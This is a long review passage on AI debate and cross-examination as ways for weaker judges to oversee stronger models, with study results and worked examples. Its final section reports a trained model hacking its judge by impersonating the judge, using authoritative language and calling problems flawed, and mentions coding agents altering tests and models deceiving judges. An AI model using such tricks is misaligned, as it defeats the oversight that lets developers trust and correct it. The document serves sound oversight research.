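Suppose two debaters argue about why a character in a long story leaves home. They have read the story and the judge hasn't. A debater who quotes the sentence in which she loses her job helps the judge a great deal, but only by supplying a fact. This doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't assess them, like the engineer with the pull request. In the 2024 study, debate didn't beat giving the judge the passage. Tests with hidden passages do resemble one real problem, a document too long for the judge to read, so their results are still useful there.

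The usual form of consultancy is also easy to beat. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 80% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the experimenters assign the wrong answer in half of the sessions, the judge is right in

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

of them. Now let the consultant choose its own answer, and suppose it chooses correctly 90% of the time. The same gullible judge is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of sessions. Debate could beat the first figure easily and still lose to the second.

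Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. Judges found a consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In the debate version, one debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway, and an opponent argued for the other. Judges then rejected wrong choices much more often, and right choices slightly more often. This is better evidence for debate than the comparison with assigned sides, because it concerns mistakes the model actually makes.

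Assigning sides may also put the debater with the false answer at a disadvantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other disputed questions, then had them debate. The models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the side they already favoured. A model assigned an answer it knows is false has to argue against its own view, which may make it easier to beat than a model that believes the false answer. However, when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better written, so quality of argument doesn't explain the difference.

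Letting debaters choose their side also has a drawback, because the side they choose isn't necessarily the one they think is right. When the same models were given a description of the judge, they tended to pick the side it suggested the judge would like, even when they had favoured the opposite side before.

### A critic that may agree

In their May 2026 experiment, Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden passage and the assigned sides. The defender wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. The critic, a copy of the same model, read the solution and decided whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the whole solution, then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the defender argued for the same solution without a critic.

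The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge who approves everything. The score starts with a separate figure for wrong solutions:

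F1 (wrong) = 2 × (wrong solutions rejected) ÷ (all wrong solutions + all solutions rejected).

The figure for right solutions is calculated the same way, with "accepted" in place of "rejected". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two figures, so right and wrong solutions count equally, even when few solutions are wrong.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts them all is 75% accurate. The F1 for right solutions is 2 × 75 ÷ (75 + 100) = 0.86, but the F1 for wrong ones is 0, so the macro-F1, which is the average of the two, is 0.43. A second judge rejects 15 of the 25 wrong solutions and 5 of the right ones. This judge is 85% accurate, ten points better than the first, and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

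The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths, which the researchers call points.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
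| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The experiment could have missed a gain of less than about three to five points in the last two pairings.

About half of the gain in the first row came from instructing the judge to distrust the defender's case, which led it to overrule correct solutions in consultancy. Without these instructions, consultancy improved by 8.2 points and debate by 1.4, which cut the gain to 7.3. That is why the range across the three successful pairings runs from 7 to 16 points.

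Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of adding a critic, at least for programming. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen judge improved by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. Accepting fewer wrong solutions matters more for training than accepting more right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Unlike the other two judges, Opus 4.5 was too strict when it worked alone. When it saw the critic's first message along with the solution, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

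### Better eyes, and a judge who looks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

Debate failed in the two pairings where the judge could already check solutions about as well as the critic, so the critic had nothing to add. The small Qwen critic was ahead of its judge by 0.7 points, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly behind its judge. A simpler explanation, that debate works because models are better at checking solutions than at writing them, doesn't account for these failures. All five debater models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but scored between 76% and 91% when they checked solutions, so if this difference were enough, debate should have worked in every pairing.

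A critic helped in one programming problem, which asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with n points and a given total of subtree sizes. A point's subtree size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the defender's program rejected only totals below n.

1. Working alone, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no problem, and accepted the program.
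2. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested an input that would break the program.
3. The judge worked out the minimum again and traced the program with n = 3 and a total of 3. Three points need a total of at least 5, because the top point counts 3 and each of the others counts at least 1.
4. The judge rejected the program.

In a failed case, the gpt-oss critic correctly said that the defender's program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge made a table of checks, and in the row for n = 0 it described a special rule that the program didn't contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

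The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Both tended to summarise the critic's claims as if they were a witness's testimony.

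Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough without the other. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions from general ability. A follow-up test supports the idea that the critic needs an advantage. Elasky and colleagues gave the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a judge of the same size as the debaters. The macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while debate's stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

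These results are also limited as evidence about safety. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion directly and done almost as well. The judge becomes necessary when the critic might be lying, and the experiment included no critic that set out to deceive.

### Rebuttals made no measurable difference

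Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that stopped after the critic's first message. In the first Qwen pairing, the macro-F1 was 0.846 without rebuttals and 0.833 with them. Across the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer labelling solutions of this kind can save money by stopping after one critique.

The tasks may partly explain this. A single input that breaks a program proves the program wrong, which leaves little to argue about. But Irving and colleagues designed the 2018 game for debates that need many exchanges to reach a point the judge can check. Rebuttals also protect a defender from false objections, but these critics raised few of those and usually erred by approving a wrong solution.

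### People who start with the wrong belief

People often have strong feelings about the answer, unlike judges of programming problems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge 121 true and false statements about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptics who thought that people had made the virus and that masks and vaccines didn't work. GPT-4o argued for assigned sides over three rounds and could cite sources that the judges couldn't read.

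Each judge gave a verdict before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Among the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be chance. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, because debate raised their accuracy by about seven points and consultancy lowered it by about seven. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

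When a lone consultant contradicted the judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

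However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because every judge did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average and had already practised. Their accuracy before the sessions was less than two points higher, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may learn more from any discussion.

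A larger study avoided this problem by having each person take part in only one session. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with an assigned side and at most 100 words per turn. The debaters wrote at the same time, because the earlier study of debaters' beliefs had found that judges favour whoever speaks second.

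The researchers first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly. Each person then chose between two specific statements, one of which fitted the mistaken general belief. For example, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

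Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debate group's rise from 58 to 68.

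This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken people, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups of this size about a quarter of the time. The debate group's final accuracy was also modest, since 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 answers right about 9% of the time. Those who began with the mistaken general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of their final answers were still wrong.

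Carro and colleagues found larger effects when they combined people's verdicts. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate among themselves, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their average confidence rose by five points.

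### Model judges gave mixed results

In the same study, AI models judged these debates in more than 40 experiments. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for judges that the researchers had given no particular belief. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
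| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. One model clearly improved, one clearly got worse, and the rest may not have changed. Most of the models also had the right answers before the debate, so there was little to correct.

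To get around this, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% after debates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51% overall, but debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when it had the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it had the false one. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the false one. The model seems to have used the debate to find support for whatever belief it had, and to have given way to a consultant who had no opponent.

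A belief assigned by a prompt isn't the same as a person's belief, though. Each model was prompted to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

Combining model judges worked less well than combining people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, an outnumbered copy gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

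In the COVID-19 study, every type of model judge was more accurate after debates than after consultancies. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and beliefs of one of their human judges, and shared that information with the debaters, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Do stronger models make better judges or better liars?

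Debate might become more or less reliable as judges and debaters improve together. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues measured this with more than a dozen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. They assigned the debaters opposite sides and hid any source passage from the judge. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its rating for general ability. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

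On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On the fourth, neither judging nor debating ratings changed much with ability. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge can become harder to fool without debaters becoming better at fooling it. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results also support this, since stronger debaters modestly raised the judges' accuracy.

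But the experiment didn't test consultancy or a judge working alone, so it can't show that the opponent helped. More capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. Each set also had only 20 questions.

The researchers used these trends to predict how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, and so on. For a final system 400 points above the first judge, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games. Debate's lead means little, because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time in a debate, while a player who acts at random almost always loses the other games. The estimate also extends the trends well beyond the data, since the debate models spanned only 274 points in general ability.

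### Which conditions go with which results

| Study | Judges | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, reading tasks | Models | A passage | Assigned | Better than consultancy or no help, but not better than showing the judge the passage |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, other tasks | Models | Greater ability, in most cases | Assigned | Better than consultancy, little or no better than no help |
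| Rahman and colleagues | People | Sources | Assigned | 70% right after debate, 60% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | Knowledge of the subject | Assigned | 58% right after debate, 49% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Often little, because many judges knew the answers | Assigned | Better, worse or unchanged, depending on the model |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairings | Models | A better eye for wrong solutions | Chosen | 7 to 16 points better than consultancy |
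| Elasky and colleagues, two pairings | Models | No such advantage | Chosen | No measurable gain |

Debate mostly helped when the debaters had something that the judge lacked and could use. Some results don't fit this pattern. In the COVID-19 study, Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but in the 2026 study, debates made the same model less accurate when the researchers gave it a belief. The difference may be that the COVID-19 debaters could cite sources. However, the results aren't directly comparable, because the COVID-19 study compares debate with consultancy, while the 2026 study compares the judge's accuracy before and after debate.

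A gap in ability between judge and debaters doesn't predict the outcome either. Human judges presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 about the subjects in the 2026 study, but they gained from its debates. Gemma-3-4B was also far weaker than the debaters, and it lost 25 points. Elasky and colleagues' second condition could explain this if Gemma failed to check what the debaters said, but nobody has measured how often the judges in the 2026 study checked for themselves.

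It is also unclear why consultancy made sceptics more accurate about COVID-19 but mainstream judges less accurate, when both groups heard a consultant who was wrong about half the time.

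## Does questioning improve verdicts in experiments?

Comparisons of debate with consultancy often change two things at once. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, for example, the judge could question the consultant but could only read the debates, so the switch to debate added an opponent and removed the judge's questions. To measure the effect of questioning, researchers need two groups of judges who hear the same kind of argument, with only one group allowed to ask questions.

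### Judges who may ask

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) made this comparison with human judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds about a story that the judges couldn't read. Some judges read the finished debate, while others could write to the debaters between rounds to ask for clarification or point out what they were unsure about. Both groups were about 88% accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges steer a debate towards their doubts.

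The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, roughly 240 for each of the four formats (two forms of debate and two of consultancy). A comparison of that size would detect a gain of seven percentage points about four times in five, but would usually miss a gain of four points.

The wrong verdicts suggest why questions didn't help more. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations from the story, while in only 5% it had failed to address a judge's question. A question can prompt a debater to find a better quotation, but a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for.

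Khan and colleagues also ran debates on 400 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the questioner, and every model that judged these debates became less accurate. They show the drop only in a chart. If about three quarters of the verdicts were right, a drop of up to six percentage points could be due to chance. The judges also all read the same transcripts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

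Questions may matter more when there is no opponent. When Khan and colleagues lengthened consultancies to as many as six rounds, model judges became more accurate, but longer debates brought no such gain. The researchers suggest that a judge who keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant. However, each extra round also added another argument from the consultant, so the questions may not have caused the improvement.

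Kenton and colleagues cited these results as their reason for not letting judges question debaters. Their closest test of questioning cut consultancies from three turns to one, which presumably left the consultant no chance to answer a question. Accuracy didn't change significantly. With 128 questions per task, a ten-point change on any one task could be due to chance. Even pooling the five text tasks without a hidden passage would reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more.

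Elasky and colleagues also left judges' questions out of their main experiment, after preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B showed no significant effect on accuracy. They don't report an effect size or the number of trials for these runs, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A single message from a critic had a much clearer effect, raising the judge's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.85 in their first Qwen pairing.

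### Questioning a skilled liar

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies when the debaters and consultants were human. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so that ability can't explain the difference. The experiment had no group without questions, so it can't show whether judges would have been right even less often in consultancies without them.

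The study shows how questioning fails. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their wrong consultancy verdicts. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote any contrary evidence it contains.

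Careful questioning brought out the evidence in some of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, and it may work better against clumsy liars. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, whereas judges could never be sure that an honest consultant was honest. The comparison covers only 76 consultancies, and judges could ask questions in all of them, so it doesn't show how much the questions helped.

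### One model examines another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to question another about a factual claim. The model that made the claim is the examinee. The examiner asks the questions and also gives the verdict.

1. The examinee answers a factual question with a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera."
2. The examiner writes questions about the claim, and the examinee answers them one at a time.
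3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
4. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers count an unclear verdict as a rejection.

In this example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus. The examiner then rejected the original claim. Examinations averaged six or seven questions.

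The results are dated, since the models were GPT-3, an early ChatGPT and a small Llama model. ChatGPT examined its own claims on four sets of up to 1,000 questions each. The majority verdict of three examinations rejected 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were false.

The table shows how well GPT-3 detected its own false claims. The scores are F1 for wrong answers, multiplied by 100. The second column gives the score for rejecting every claim, calculated from the share of claims that were false.

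| Set of questions | Reject every claim | Ask "Are you sure?" | Examine without follow-ups | Examine with follow-ups | Majority of three examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 34 | 29 | 74 | 74 | 79 |
| TriviaQA | 41 | 32 | 71 | 72 | 77 |
| Natural Questions | 67 | 32 | 68 | 69 | 78 |
| PopQA | 72 | 35 | 68 | 72 | 76 |

Examination worked much better than asking GPT-3 whether it was sure. But on the last two sets, where about half of the claims were false, one examination did little or no better than rejecting every claim. Follow-up questions also added less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report that the score on Natural Questions fell from 78 to 68 when they removed the follow-ups, but the 78 comes from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination scored 68.5 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from repeating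 the examination and taking a vote.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because Cohen and colleagues never had a fresh copy of the model judge each claim without questioning anyone. The examiner may have recognised some false claims from its own knowledge, whatever the examinee said.

### Planning the questions

The Cross-Examiner, which Villa and colleagues built to write questions with predicted answers, chooses its questions more systematically. It reduces the original question and the model's explanation to short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then looks for facts about one of the possible answers, giving priority to facts that form a chain. In the charity-dinner example, "Jewish person, was, donating items" leads to "donating items, is, giving items". A language model turns this chain into a question.

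The best version of the Cross-Examiner earned full marks in 45% of attempts (18 of 40), against 38% (23 of 60) for the best version that relied on a language model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Cross-Examiner's lead is clearer in the averages across all versions, at about 31% against 20%, although it more often failed to produce a usable question. All of these figures come from 20 explanations that one model wrote for one set of questions about social bias, and none of them measures whether asking the generated questions would improve a verdict.

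In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, one model challenged another's answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioning model rejected most of these defences. Surviving a challenge is therefore sometimes a sign of a correct answer, but without a comparison to a model that judged the same answers without asking anything, these results don't show that questioning improved the verdicts.

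### Consistently wrong, or honest and unstable

A contradiction proves that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one, and statements that don't contradict each other can still both be false. About half of GPT-3's claims on Natural Questions were false. After three examinations and a vote, 79% of the rejected claims were false, but so were about 22% of the accepted ones.

Some false claims survive questioning because they are consistent with the model's other beliefs. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. Under questioning, it repeated the figure and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The examinee's answers describe a cube, so they were consistent with each other.

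Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false supporting answer about 80% of the time. When the examiner caught a false claim, the examinee had done so only about half the time. False supporting answers can therefore help a false claim escape detection, as long as they are consistent with one another.

Questioning can also lead an examiner to reject a true claim. In about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim, the examinee had answered one of the questions wrongly. For example, a model may name a film's director correctly but get the release date wrong, and an examiner that detects the conflict may reject the correct claim about the director.

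A model's answers can also vary at random. Villa and colleagues couldn't rule out that some inconsistencies came from randomness in the model's output rather than flawed reasoning. A questioner can check this by repeating a question word for word. If the answers differ as much as they do when the question is reworded, the rewording probably didn't cause the difference.

Finally, a consistent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A model that picks an answer because of a stereotype could give the same respectable reason every time, and follow-up questions about that reason would reveal nothing wrong. Villa and colleagues therefore treat consistency as a useful property of an explanation, but not as proof that the explanation is accurate.

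### The experiment that would test the theory

In theory, cross-examination needs a questioner who gains by exposing the defender and a defender restored to its state before the attack. None of these experiments had both. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge asked the questions, and the debaters answered after reading everything said so far. Cohen and colleagues told the GPT-3 examiner to try to prove the claim wrong, so it acted somewhat like an opponent, but the examinee could still see its earlier answers. The Cross-Examiner has no side in a debate. Guan and colleagues' digit experiment used a protocol that rewinds the prover, but the questioner was neutral and every prover was honest. Barnes and colleagues had opposing questioners in 2019 but couldn't restore a person to an earlier state. Kenton and colleagues list debate with cross-examination as future work.

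A direct test could compare four versions of the same debate. In each, a defender supports an answer, an opponent attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right.

| Version | Who asks | Who answers | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | Nobody | Nobody | The effect of an opponent alone |
| Ordinary questions | The opponent | The defender, who has read the whole debate | Whether questions add anything |
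| Restored copy | The opponent | A copy of the defender from just after the disputed claim | Whether removing the defender's memory matters |
| Neutral questioner | A model with no stake in the verdict | The same kind of restored copy | Whether the questioner needs to be an opponent |

The judge should read the same amount of text in every version, so that the effect of extra information isn't mistaken for the effect of questioning. Some of the wrong answers should be the defender's own mistakes. For others, the researchers should tell the defender to use ambiguous wording and change its meaning when challenged, because restored copies are meant to defeat this tactic. The researchers should report right and wrong answers separately, because cross-examination might expose more lies but also lead judges to reject more true answers. A record of every question would show how often honest defenders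 contradict themselves.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, an experiment would need about 900 independent verdicts for each of the four versions, or 3,600 in all. This is feasible even with human judges, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts over their whole project.

If restored copies helped only against defenders who shift their meaning, the result would support the theory. If ordinary questions worked equally well, restoring the defender would be unnecessary, at least for defenders of that ability. A finding of no benefit would be harder to interpret, because a model told to be evasive may be much less skilled at it than the people in the 2019 debates were.

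## What happens when models are trained in these roles?

When researchers tell a model to be evasive, it uses tricks it has already learned, but training can teach it new ones. If the judge tends to accept objections in bold type, training will reinforce bold type once a critic has used it a few times by chance.

Training gives models thousands of chances to find the judge's weak spots, so a protocol that works with untrained models may fail with trained ones. Training can also make a protocol work better, because a critic that misses most errors at first may learn to find them. Elasky and colleagues did not train models in their experiments, so the gains they measured could shrink or grow with training.

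### Two early attempts

At Anthropic in 2023, Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two debaters each wrote one argument for an assigned answer, quoting from a passage that the judge couldn't read. Neither saw the other's argument, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Training rewarded the argument for the answer the judge preferred and penalized the other equally. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions.

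On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions, so memorised answers don't explain the rise. Much of the gain may have come from training the judge rather than from better debating, because judges weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters while keeping the judge fixed. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on verdicts from earlier experiments, because without this training it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They then trained the much smaller Llama 3 8B to debate QuALITY questions over two turns. The debater wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident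 in the debater's side. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier debates.

Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words in their speeches, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an ordinary GPT-4o as judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge they had trained against.

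Rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Across all stages of training, judges were right after 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, which have no rebuttals. Judges were equally accurate after debates with only one turn.

Both studies assigned the answers and measured whether the judge could choose between them. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who had worked on the 2023 human debates pointed out that developers' final goal is more accurate answers from the model they are training, not just a more accurate supervisor. To test that, the model has to come up with its own answers.

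### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might learn to alter the tests its code is supposed to pass. The researchers worry that if such tricks keep earning rewards, the model may learn to ignore what users want in other tasks too.

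In their debates, Alice, the defender, solved a competition maths problem. Bob, the critic, wrote a short critique, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both Alice and Bob. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems the researchers had kept out of training. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

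The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the baseline, the same judge rewarded Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which showed roughly how well Alice could do with perfect rewards. In debate and the baseline, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

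MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. For wrong answers, FP is the number it accepts and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. Alice then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at maths, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Her reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

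In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked early and then declined. With Bob, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Her peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

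The reported 99.87% probability that debate was better overstates how certain the two-point gain at the peak is. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes it overconfident. They also had only three training runs for the baseline, four for debate and one for the answer key.

Debate's steadiness matters more in practice because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop the baseline training at the right moment. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

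Kenton and colleagues report that a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up the hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and after the peak her accuracy fell faster than in the baseline.

### What Alice and Bob learned

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% she did it almost always. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

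A second experiment suggests why such tricks spread. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's rewards on new problems fell much more under the answer key than under the judge. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. The model could therefore learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on a few problems.

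With Bob in the debate, Alice no longer relied on impersonation, though she still took shortcuts. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even though he was prompted to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

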